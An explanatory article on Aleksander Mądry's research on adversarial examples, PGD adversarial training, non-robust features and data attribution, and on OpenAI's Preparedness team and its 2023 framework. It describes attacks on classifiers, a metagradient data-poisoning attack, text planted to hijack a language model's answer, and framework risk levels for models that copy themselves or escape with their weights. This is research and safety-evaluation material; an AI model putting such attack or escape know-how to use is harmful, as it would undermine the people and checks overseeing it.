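# Aleksander Mądry on adversarial robustness, OpenAI Preparedness and AI policy

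## Adversarial examples and training against worst-case inputs

Aleksander Mądry is a professor of computer science at MIT. His best-known research concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a machine learning model get them wrong. He and his students also developed a widely used method of training models to withstand them. He later became the first Head of Preparedness at OpenAI.

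Mądry studied in Wrocław, Poland, before coming to MIT. By his own account, he finished his PhD there in 2011, spent a year at Microsoft Research, taught at EPFL in Lausanne and returned to MIT in 2015. He first worked on graph algorithms, especially the maximum flow problem, which asks how much a network of pipes, roads or cables can carry from one point to another when every link has a limited capacity. When he won a prize for theoretical computer science in 2018, the citation was still mostly about this work (MIT CSAIL, *Aleksander Madry wins the Presburger Award*, 2018). MIT School of Engineering's profile *Aleksander Madry*, written before he returned to MIT, also mentions his interest in modeling and coping with uncertainty in optimization problems. He carried that interest into machine learning, where he studied whether people could rely on the models.

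### Why tiny changes add up

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "cat". A computer stores the photograph as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard test set, consists of color pictures in ten classes. Each picture is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three color values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. The classifier combines these numbers with its internal numbers, called weights, to give each label a score.

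The loss measures how wrong the classifier is on one example. It is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss would change if each adjustable number increased slightly. Training repeatedly computes the gradient for the weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss. An attacker can instead compute the gradient for the pixels and adjust them to increase the loss.

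A simple image classifier multiplies each of an image's 3,072 pixel values by a weight, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is positive. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and pixel values run from 0 to 1. An attacker may change each value by at most 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps, which is hard to see. The attacker raises the values with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights. Each change adds at most about 0.0003 to the total, but together they add 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96, which can easily be enough to change the answer.

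Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because its contributions mostly cancel, leaving a typical shift of about 0.017. A classifier can therefore be stable under random noise and still fail under a change chosen to fool it. Deep networks are nonlinear, but they often behave almost linearly over distances this short.

The limit of 8/255 is the perturbation budget, written ε: the largest change that the attacker may make to any input value.

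### Training on the worst case

By 2017 researchers had proposed a good many attacks and defenses, but nobody could tell whether a given defense stopped a whole class of attacks or only the ones its inventors had tried. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2018, started from the guarantee they wanted and worked back to a training method. The goal fits on one line:

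min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where no entry of δ exceeds ε in size

Here x is an input, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, L the loss, δ the attacker's change and E the average over the data. In the inner part, the attacker finds the permitted change to each example that makes the loss as large as possible. In the outer part, the defender chooses weights that make this worst-case loss small on average. If the worst-case loss on an example is close to zero, no attack using a permitted change can succeed on it.

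The hard part is the inner maximum. The group's tool for it was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one step:

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇L) )

In each step of projected gradient descent (PGD), the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels (∇L), keeps only the signs, and moves every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then takes any value that differs from the original by more than ε and moves it back to the edge of that range. PGD takes many of these small steps, recomputing the gradient each time, whereas the older fast gradient sign method takes a single large one.

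Adversarial training runs this attack inside the training loop. For each picture in a batch, the program picks a random starting point within the budget around it and runs PGD from there. It then updates the weights using the altered pictures and their correct labels. A theorem by Danskin justifies this update when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that neither condition holds for these networks, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily during training.

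The loss has many separate peaks within the budget, so PGD's uphill steps could easily end on one far below the worst case. To test this, the group restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The runs ended on different peaks that were far apart but nearly the same height. From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone (a "first-order" attacker) will do much better than PGD, and that a network trained to withstand PGD will therefore withstand other first-order attacks. They compared this with cryptography, where security rests on the assumption that attackers have limited computing power. The experiments don't rule out an isolated higher peak, which an attacker might find by other means.

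The experiments also showed that weaker versions of the method fail. Networks trained on the one-step attack with a large budget learned to handle that attack but had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained on PGD assigned every picture to the same class, and although they could learn the task from ordinary pictures, learning to be robust required a much larger network.

On MNIST, a set of black-and-white handwritten digits, the attack budget was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is large, since a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every picture uniformly gray. The adversarially trained network got 98.8% of unaltered digits right. Its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs a model still gets right under a stated attack and budget, was 89.3% under the strongest attack, PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. A normally trained network fell to 6.4% under the one-step attack. On CIFAR-10, with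 a budget of 8 out of 255, the adversarially trained network got 87.3% of unaltered pictures right and had a robust accuracy of 45.8% under PGD. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory" but also wrote that "secure neural networks are within reach".

### Why this defense held when others fell

The group published its code and ran two public challenges inviting anyone to break the networks. This mattered because a defender has to show that no attack succeeds, and defenders who test their own work can easily stop looking too early.

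In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses accepted at the same ICLR conference, all presented as resistant to attackers with full knowledge of the network. They found that seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients. Such a defense disrupts the gradients PGD needs to find adversarial examples, but the examples still exist.

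Some of these defenses passed the image through a step with no usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran that step normally in the forward direction and substituted a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For defenses that added randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Where a defense chained together so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded, they rewrote the problem in different variables. They broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partly, and four of the seven dropped to 0% accuracy.

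Mądry's CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy under attack, about what his group had reported in 2017. Athalye and colleagues concluded that adversarial training does not hide the gradient. They also listed signs of a bad evaluation, such as a one-step attack that beats PGD or an attack that sometimes fails even with no limit on how much it can change the image, and noted that Mądry's group had already checked for all of them. They cautioned that other researchers had found adversarial training hard to scale to ImageNet, a far larger set of photographs, and that training against one kind of change gives only limited protection against others.

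I would give most of the credit to the honest test. A claim of 46% accuracy under attack is more useful than a claim of 90% if only the lower figure holds up when others test it. Mądry later joined Carlini and two others in a 2020 paper on how to tailor attacks to the particular defense being tested.

### What robustness costs

Adversarial training obviously takes more computing time than normal training. The CIFAR-10 recipe runs seven PGD steps for every update of the weights, and each step needs its own gradient. Less expectedly, adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. The large CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% with normal training and 87.3% with adversarial training.

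*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), a paper from Mądry's group, describes a small artificial task in which a robust classifier must lose some accuracy. The label is either +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, say 10,000, each consisting of random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted toward the label by 0.03. A single weak feature predicts the label barely better than a coin toss, but the average of all of them gives the right label more than 99% of the time, because averaging shrinks the noise to 0.01 while the shift stays at 0.03.

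An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.06 can turn a lean of +0.03 into −0.03 in every weak feature, and their average is then right less than 1% of the time. The strong feature, at +1 or −1, hardly changes.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can combine the accuracy of the weak features with the robustness of the strong one. In ordinary data the strong feature contradicts the weak ones in 5% of cases. A classifier with 99% accuracy is wrong on only 1% of inputs, so it must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of those contradictions. Under attack the weak features always point the wrong way, so the strong feature contradicts them in 95% of cases. The classifier still follows the weak features in at least four-fifths of these, so it gets at most a fifth of 95% right, which is 19%. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p and the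 classifier's ordinary error is e, its accuracy under attack is at most e × p/(1 − p).

More data does not help, since the conflict is built into the task. But the task also assumes the conclusion to some extent, because it contains no feature that is both hard to alter and able to predict the label almost perfectly. People seem to use such features to recognize real photographs. Tsipras and colleagues replied that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use brittle patterns that people ignore. The group calls these patterns non-robust features and went on to study them.

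Evidence from real data fits the theory reasonably well. Tsipras and colleagues found that, with full training sets, ordinary accuracy fell as adversarial training allowed larger perturbations. With very few examples, especially on MNIST, adversarial training raised ordinary accuracy, much as extra training data would. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that the more accurate ones tended to fail under smaller changes to the input.

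Robust training may also need more data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues studied two overlapping clouds of points in d dimensions, one for each label. They chose the overlap so that one example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error on unperturbed inputs. For a fixed perturbation budget, a robust classifier needs about √d times as many examples, up to a logarithmic factor, whatever the learning algorithm. With 3,072 dimensions, √d is about 55.

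Under attack, the CIFAR-10 network also classified its training pictures almost perfectly but got only 47% of new ones right. MNIST is easier because its pixels are nearly all black or white, and rounding each one to the nearer of the two removes most small changes. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this kind of rounding removes the need for extra data in a second artificial task, where each feature has only two possible values.

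A shortage of data can be remedied, unlike the conflict in Tsipras's task, and the added data need not have labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the robust error into ordinary mistakes and answers that change when the input changes slightly (instability). Instability can be measured without knowing the correct answer, so unlabeled pictures are enough. Their version of adversarial training improved robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that in some settings more data widens the gap between adversarial and normal training.

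### Would anyone attack this way?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) questioned the pixel budget used in all of this work. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make changes that no person could detect, and found no compelling example. People who illegally stream a boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate it. Spammers create their images from scratch. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can reliably do so by knocking it over, without any knowledge of machine learning.

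An attacker can also wait for the network to make a mistake on an ordinary input, and a defense that lowers ordinary accuracy makes such mistakes more common. Whether the defense is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. By a rough calculation from the 2017 figures, if PGD reduces an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 95.2% to about zero, the defended network is more accurate overall only when attackers supply more than about 15% of the inputs, which is a high share for most systems.

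Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagreed with the others on part of this and explained why in a section of the paper. He argued that counting errors doesn't capture what matters for security, which is whether an error is easy to find, repeatable and shared by many models. Adversarial examples often have all three properties, so a defender might reasonably accept more ordinary mistakes to eliminate them.

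Gilmer and colleagues also tested Mądry's MNIST defense under different rules. As of July 2018, nobody had broken it within its own rules, despite many attempts. When Gilmer's team altered only the background and left the digit clearly legible, robust accuracy was 0%. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also fooled the network, typically within six tries, and required no access to its weights.

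Mądry's group had already conceded part of this objection. The 2017 paper called for better measures of visual similarity, and Tsipras and colleagues wrote that the right set of changes depends on the application. The group's fullest answer was *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017), which Mądry co-wrote seven months before the objection. The researchers rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width, much as a tilted camera would, without limiting how much the pixels changed.

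Under the worst combination of rotation and shift, accuracy fell from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. Even a random rotation and shift cut CIFAR-10 accuracy to 61%. Training against pixel changes did not protect against these changes. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network had 1% accuracy under the worst combination, compared with 26% for the normal one.

The study also limits the case for PGD. Engstrom and colleagues found that gradient steps on the angle and shift left the CIFAR-10 network with 63% accuracy, while checking a grid of combinations left it with 3%. The loss has local maxima of very different heights, and an attacker who follows the gradient gets stuck on low ones. The conjecture about first-order attackers applies to small pixel changes and does not carry over to other kinds of changes.

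The min-max idea carried over better. Engstrom and colleagues applied ten random transformations to each training image and trained on the version with the highest loss. At test time, they also took a majority vote of the model's predictions on several transformed copies of each image. Together, the two methods raised worst-case accuracy to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

The objection mostly succeeds as a criticism of security claims. Resistance to changes of 8/255 is little evidence of security against a determined attacker with other options, and the phrase "secure neural networks" overstated what the 2017 experiments had shown. But Gilmer and colleagues explicitly left room for other reasons to study small changes, and Mądry's group had one from the start: a network that changes its answer when the picture looks the same has not learned the concept reliably, whether or not anybody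 attacks it.

### Where image robustness stands

CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 remains a standard test. On RobustBench, a public benchmark that runs a fixed set of strong attacks on every entry, a 2019 model trained with extra unlabeled pictures scores 59.53%. A 2023 model scores 71.1% on the same test, the highest of the three results in CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*. That is a real improvement on the earlier 46%, though the attacks differ somewhat. Almost three in ten of the tiny pictures are still vulnerable to a change that is hard to see.

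*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) still treats robustness and accuracy as competing aims, but it focuses on models that face new conditions after release, where shortcuts learned from the training data stop working. It proposes favoring features that cause the label over those that are merely correlated with it.

Only some of the lessons carried over to language models. Text has no obvious counterpart to the 8/255 limit used for images, and someone who wants a forbidden answer from a chatbot can type anything, which is much closer to the attackers Gilmer and colleagues had in mind. Testing a defense against people who know how it works is as necessary as it was for images. Developers combine several protections rather than relying on one training method to stop every attack. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes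 layers of protection including isolated environments during research, tests of the model's behavior, monitoring, and safeguards that block misuse.

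## What models take from their training data

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples to faint patterns in photographs that predict the correct label but that people do not notice. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so networks learn these patterns too, and an attacker can reverse them with a change nobody sees. At the time, many researchers regarded adversarial examples as defects that came from too little data or from fitting noise, and that better training would remove. Mądry was one of the paper's six authors, and much of his group's later research investigates more broadly what in the training data makes a model behave as it does.

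### Patterns that predict well and break easily

A feature, in this work, is any function that turns an input into a number, such as a score for how furry an animal looks. The researchers scaled every feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and wrote the label y as +1 or −1. They then defined three terms:

- A feature f is useful if E[ y · f(x) ] is above zero, which means that f tends to have the same sign as the label.
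- A useful feature is robust if E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] is also above zero, where δ is again the attacker's change.
- A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can push that second average below zero.

In Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task, the strong feature is robust because the attacker lowers its usefulness only from 0.90 to 0.84. The average of the many weak features, scaled the same way, is more useful, at about 0.95, but it is non-robust because the attacker lowers its usefulness to −0.95.

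Nobody can list the features of real photographs, so the group used trained networks as stand-ins. In the first experiment, they recorded the activity of an adversarially trained network's last layer before the output, which holds the features the network uses. For each training picture, say a frog, they picked another picture at random and changed its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps until it produced nearly the same activity. They labeled the result "frog". Because the starting picture had nothing to do with the label, only the features used by the adversarially trained network could still help predict it.

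They then trained a new network on these pictures, with no attacks during training, and tested it on the original CIFAR-10 test pictures. As a control, they used the same procedure with a normally trained network to build a second set of pictures. The budget ε here limits the overall size of the change (the square root of the summed squares), not the change to each value.

| How the network was trained | Unaltered pictures | Attack, ε = 0.25 | Attack, ε = 0.5 |
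|---|---|---|---|
| Normally, on the original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Normally, on the robust set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Normally, on the control set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially, on the original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the data made an ordinarily trained network far more robust, so the fragility cannot come entirely from the training method. But the robust set does not replace adversarial training, because it gives much less protection and building it requires an adversarially trained network.

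In the second experiment, the researchers took a picture of a cat, chose a wrong class such as "deer", and used PGD to make a tiny change that made a normally trained network classify it as a deer. They labeled the altered picture "deer" and repeated the process for the whole training set. To a person, every picture looks like the original with the wrong label. A new network trained only on this set should learn nothing useful unless the tiny changes themselves contain real information about deer.

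With wrong labels picked at random, the new network classified 63.3% of normal CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The group also tried a fixed rule that relabeled all cats as "deer", all deer as "dog", and so on. This test is harder because a network that learned the visible shapes would label every new cat a deer and score close to zero. The network trained under this rule still classified 43.7% correctly. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad animal classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with the fixed rule.

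The result also suggests that an adversarial example made for one network often fools another because both have learned the same non-robust features. The group trained five network designs on the fixed-rule set. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from that set.

### Bugs as well

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper and the group's replies. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed to a flaw in the random-label version. PGD can also slightly strengthen robust features of the target class, and when the labels are random, nothing in the pictures counteracts this. Goh estimated that robust features could explain at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy. The fixed-rule version avoids this problem because its robust features point strongly to the wrong label.

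Nakkiran (2019) raised a more basic challenge in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* by building adversarial examples that contain no useful features. Nakkiran trained ten extra networks and changed each picture so that the target network gave the chosen wrong answer while the other ten still gave the right one. These changes fooled the target 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas ordinary PGD fooled a fresh network 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment with these examples, the new network got only 2.5% of normal test pictures right, because it had learned to match the visible shapes with their wrong labels.

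Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile when the data contain no fragile pattern. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule solves this task even if an attacker can change each pixel by 0.9. A network trained until it had memorized the wrong labels failed under changes of 0.01, but one trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

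In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted these examples and said they had never meant that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. A footnote in the original paper had already acknowledged that they can be, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. Engstrom and colleagues also noted that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer between models and that models learn nothing useful from training on them. This fits their account of why other adversarial examples do transfer and are useful for training.

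The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. Standard attacks such as PGD do exploit patterns that help classify normal pictures, so removing every bug would still leave networks vulnerable. It is less clear how much of the vulnerability comes from these patterns, and the amount depends on the attack. When Nakkiran ran his own version of the fixed-rule experiment with ordinary PGD and a budget of 8/255, the new network gave the correct label for 23.7% of test pictures and the wrong label assigned by the rule for 40.4%, so the visible shapes had a stronger effect than the patterns added by the attack.

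Later papers keep the distinction. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes calling non-robust features "useful". It argues that a network should be able to learn good general representations from a truly useful feature alone, and that non-robust features fall short of this. Some alignment researchers took the original result as evidence that a model can pass ordinary tests by relying on patterns its designers never intended, and cited it when arguing for methods that examine the inside of networks.

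### Predicting a model's answer from its training set

The 2019 experiments show that networks learn patterns people miss, but they don't show which training pictures are responsible for a given answer. Data attribution means estimating how each training example affects a model's output. The obvious test is to remove some examples, train the model again and compare the outputs. In *Datamodels* (2022), Ilyas, Park and colleagues did this hundreds of thousands of times and then fitted a simple function to the results.

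They fix one test picture. They draw a random half of the training set, train a network on it from scratch, and record its margin on the test picture: the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any other. A positive margin means a correct answer. After many rounds they have a long table showing which training pictures were present each time and what margin resulted. To this table they fit a linear function, the datamodel:

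predicted margin = baseline + sum of the weights of the training examples present

Suppose the baseline is 0.2 and three training examples have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.1. With all three present, the predicted margin is 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.9. Removing only the first example lowers it to 0.4. Removing only the third raises it to 1.0, because that example's weight is negative.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so each datamodel has 50,000 weights. On the assumption that any one answer depends on few examples, the fitting procedure penalizes the total size of the weights, which sets most of them to exactly zero. A fit to 300,000 networks without this penalty was less accurate than a fit to 10,000 networks with it.

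For the main CIFAR-10 results, the group trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the data and used the same networks for every test picture. Each network took 17 seconds to train on one GPU. On new random halves, the correlation between predicted and actual margins was above 0.99. The "actual" margin is an average over 100 networks trained on the same half, because two networks trained on identical data can differ by chance. A datamodel therefore describes what a training method tends to produce and cannot account for the quirks of a single network.

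The effects of using random halves of the training set are easier to predict because the datamodel was fitted to them. Ilyas and colleagues also removed chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 pictures, including those with the largest weights. The predicted and actual effects of these removals still had a correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a set of satellite images.

This let them measure how few examples an answer depends on. For about half of the CIFAR-10 test pictures they examined, removing some 200 well-chosen training pictures, or 0.4% of the set, was enough to make the network misclassify the test picture on average. For a fifth of the test pictures, removing 40 was enough. The best rival selection method had to remove more than 600 to flip the same fifth. Retraining confirmed the estimates for over 90% of the pictures. The largest weights also tended to belong to training pictures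 that looked like the test picture. Some were near-duplicates of it, so part of the benchmark was measuring memorization.

### TRAK and ContextCite

Hundreds of thousands of training runs are feasible for a network that trains in 17 seconds, but not for a large one. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) uses four main steps to estimate the weights from a handful of trained models.

1. They linearize the trained model. Close to its final weights, the output changes roughly in proportion to any change in the weights, and the gradient gives the rates. This turns a deep network into a logistic regression, a simple classifier, whose inputs are gradients.
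2. They compress the gradients. A gradient has one number per weight, often many millions, so they multiply it by a random matrix to get a much shorter list. A classical theorem guarantees that this approximately preserves how similar any two gradients are.
3. They estimate each example's effect, using a formula that statisticians have long had for deleting one example from a logistic regression.
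4. They average the results over several models, each trained on a random part of the data, to reduce the influence of chance. A final adjustment sets small scores to zero.

For one model, the score of training example i for a test input z is

score = φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)

where φ is a compressed gradient, Φ stacks the compressed gradients of all training examples, and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to example i's correct label. A training example scores high if it changes the model in the same direction as the test input does, if few other examples do so, and if the model has not already mastered it.

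To compare methods, Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodeling score. They draw 100 random halves of the training set and train five models on each. For every test input, an attribution method predicts the output for each half by adding up the scores of the examples in it. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the models' actual outputs, averaged over 2,000 test inputs. Judging whether the top-ranked examples seem relevant is a weaker test, because a method can do well by finding lookalikes that had no effect on the output. On CIFAR-10 and on a language task with the model BERT, TRAK matched datamodels with 100 to 1,000 times less computing time.

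The same idea works on the text a language model reads while answering. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), which Mądry co-wrote, deletes random sets of sentences from the supplied documents, records how likely the model's original answer remains, and fits a sparse linear function to the results. The method takes little compute because nothing needs retraining, and in one example 32 such deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences. The sentences it finds caused the model's statement but may not support it, so the method can show where the model misread a document. The researchers used it to check statements, to cut irrelevant text before asking again, and to find text planted to hijack the answer.

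### Larger models and exact gradients

Researchers commonly study a large model's training data by experimenting on a small model and hoping the results carry over. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested whether this works. They trained language models of several sizes on ten different training sets and checked whether the sets that helped small models also helped a 760-million-parameter model. The results for models with 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less computing power, generally tracked the large model's closely, in some cases even on tasks where the small models did no better than guessing. For models trained with 370 times less computing power, the match was weak on two of six test sets, both question-answering tasks.

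Khaddaj and colleagues also computed TRAK scores on small image networks and used them to predict the behavior of a large one. On ImageNet, using a network 1,000 times smaller lowered the linear datamodeling score only from 0.21 to 0.19. But even a correlation of 0.21 leaves most of the variation unexplained, which they attributed to chance in training and the weakness of existing methods.

A different line of work removes the approximation. Training is a long series of small updates that a computer can differentiate, so in principle one can compute exactly how the final output would change if a given example counted slightly more. This calculation runs backward through every intermediate state of the model, and storing them all takes too much memory. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas, Mądry and colleagues (2025) save only a few of these states and rerun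 short stretches of training to recover the rest. The number of stored states then grows only with the logarithm of the number of training steps.

With standard training, the exact gradients were useless and often infinite, because tiny changes in the data had erratic effects. The group therefore modified the training procedure until the effects were smooth. They could then use the gradients to improve or degrade a training set step by step. Their data-poisoning attack cut CIFAR-10 accuracy from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack had lowered it only to 91%.

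Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), writing without Mądry, applied these gradients to data attribution in *MAGIC*. They fix every source of chance, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, so that their predictions are about one specific model. When they removed a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, the correlation between MAGIC's predictions and the retrained model's actual loss was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, and earlier methods did no better than guessing. The comparison puts TRAK at some disadvantage, because TRAK estimates the average over many training runs, but people often want to know about a specific model.

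MAGIC needs a separate calculation for each test input, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. This is less than TRAK needs for one input, but far more for thousands. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), Chen, Golubovic and colleagues reduce the computation by measuring well-chosen combinations of test inputs in each run and reconstructing the individual results. They tested this on a small image network and a language model with 92 million parameters. *GUILD* (2026) uses MAGIC to guide the collection of demonstrations for systems that learn tasks by imitation.

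### When examples act together

All of these methods add up the effects of individual examples, but those effects are not always independent. Suppose a training set contains two nearly identical pictures, and either one is enough to raise the margin on a test picture by 0.8. Removing one changes nothing, but removing both lowers the margin by 0.8, and no pair of weights, one for each picture, can predict both results. A method that measures small changes around the full training set, as MAGIC does, gives each picture a weight near zero and misses the effect of removing both. A datamodel fitted on random halves of the training set gives each a weight of 0.4, because whenever one is missing, the other is missing half the time. It correctly predicts the effect of removing both, but wrongly predicts that removing one lowers the margin by 0.4.

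Experiments on image classifiers suggest that this matters little. The datamodel correlation of 0.96 covers groups chosen for their similarity to the test picture, where duplicates should cause the most trouble. Ilyas and colleagues also fitted datamodels on subsets ranging from 10% to 75% of the data and found that different sizes suited different questions. MAGIC's predictions are nearly perfect when 1% of the data is missing and get worse as the share approaches 20%, as expected when a straight line approximates a curve.

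Language models are a harder case. *Under the Influence* (2026) chose behaviors that seemed likely to depend on particular examples and still found that interactions across examples played a considerable role. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, warns that its scores may miss groups of sentences that matter only together. To check the scores, the study trained 270 models with different groups removed. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) adds a correction for each pair of examples in a group. This correction would handle the case of the two pictures, but not effects that appear only when three or more examples are missing.

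The objection about scale is stronger. The 2025 result on small and large models mostly concerns whole training sets, a coarser question than the effect of one document, and its largest model is tiny by current standards. MAGIC's best language result covers only the fine-tuning data of a two-billion-parameter model, not its far larger pretraining data. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* cites the 2025 result as a reason for hope, but also cites a finding that the texts influencing larger models share less wording with the question. Removing data at random is also a less demanding test than removing everything on one subject, as a developer worried about a dangerous skill would want to do.

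In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) still call it a "fundamental open problem" to find which training data most influenced a language model's output. Their method adjusts the model slightly toward and away from a text it has generated, then finds the training texts on which the model's loss changes most. This avoids retraining, but like every other data attribution method, it requires access to the training data, which the leading AI companies rarely share.

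## OpenAI's Preparedness team and Mądry's later roles

In October 2023 OpenAI announced that Mądry would lead Preparedness, a new team that would find out whether the company's most advanced models could help cause a catastrophe. According to OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*, the team would measure what the models could do, have its own people try to misuse them, forecast how the dangers would grow and help protect against them. It would start with four areas: persuasion aimed at individuals, cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and models that copy themselves and adapt without human help. The team would also write a policy on testing, protective measures and accountability, which became the Preparedness Framework.

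At the same time, OpenAI opened a public contest offering $25,000 in credits for each of the ten best ideas about misuses it might have overlooked. Hundreds of people entered, and about 70% of them emphasized persuasion.

In the December talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Madry (2023) placed the Preparedness team between two others. Safety Systems dealt with misuse of OpenAI's current products, and Superalignment dealt with AI systems that might themselves harm people. Preparedness would track what malicious people could do with AI as the models improved. Mądry said the field had little science so far, and that anyone who declares a risk "not real yet" needs very good grounds. Researchers had learned a similar lesson from adversarial examples, where failing to find an attack is weak evidence that none exists.

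On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Mądry reportedly resigned that night, along with two other senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor. Altman was back as chief executive within a week, and Mądry also returned.

### The rules of December 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) appeared a month later. It covers risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or kill or severely harm many people. The team rates each model as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories, and the restrictions begin at High. In cybersecurity, for example, a Low model helps attackers only with side tasks such as translation, while a Medium one might double the speed of a skilled attacker.

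| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Develops valuable attacks on well-defended targets without human help, or carries out a whole operation from a detailed plan | Does so for all kinds of software, or invents and runs a new kind of attack given only a broad goal |
| CBRN | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a threat, or lets an expert develop a new one | Gives anyone such help with a known threat, lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or does the whole job itself with laboratory equipment |
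| Persuasion | Is as persuasive as a person who can change opinion across a country | Can convince almost anyone to act against their own interest |
| Model autonomy | Completes open-ended research tasks that are a significant step toward improving itself | Survives and copies itself in the outside world, escapes with its own weights, or does AI research entirely alone |

Each model gets two scores per category, both meant to reflect the worst the model could do. The first comes from testing versions without any safeguards, including some trained further for the particular misuse, and it determines how well OpenAI must protect the model from theft. The second comes from repeating the tests with the safeguards in place, and it determines whether OpenAI may release the model. The team repeats the tests during training, including whenever the effective computing power more than doubles.

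Suppose a model halfway through training scores Medium in three categories but High in CBRN before safeguards. That one High score requires OpenAI to tighten its security, because a thief who copied the weights could remove the safeguards. OpenAI may continue training the model but may not release it yet. Engineers then train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and the team tests it again. OpenAI may release the model only if the score has fallen to Medium. Restricting access to trusted users also counts as a safeguard, so a limited release might be possible sooner.

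If the team forecasts that a larger successor will reach Critical in cybersecurity by the end of its training, OpenAI must stop that training until safeguards can keep the score at High or below. It also needs dependable evidence that the model won't start a Critical-risk task unless explicitly told to. Work that only makes the model safer may continue.

The Preparedness team runs the tests and reports monthly, but it does not make these decisions. Its reports go to a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff, which recommends what to do. The chief executive or a chosen delegate then decides, and the board of directors may reverse the decision. The company's leaders may act without waiting for the advisory group.

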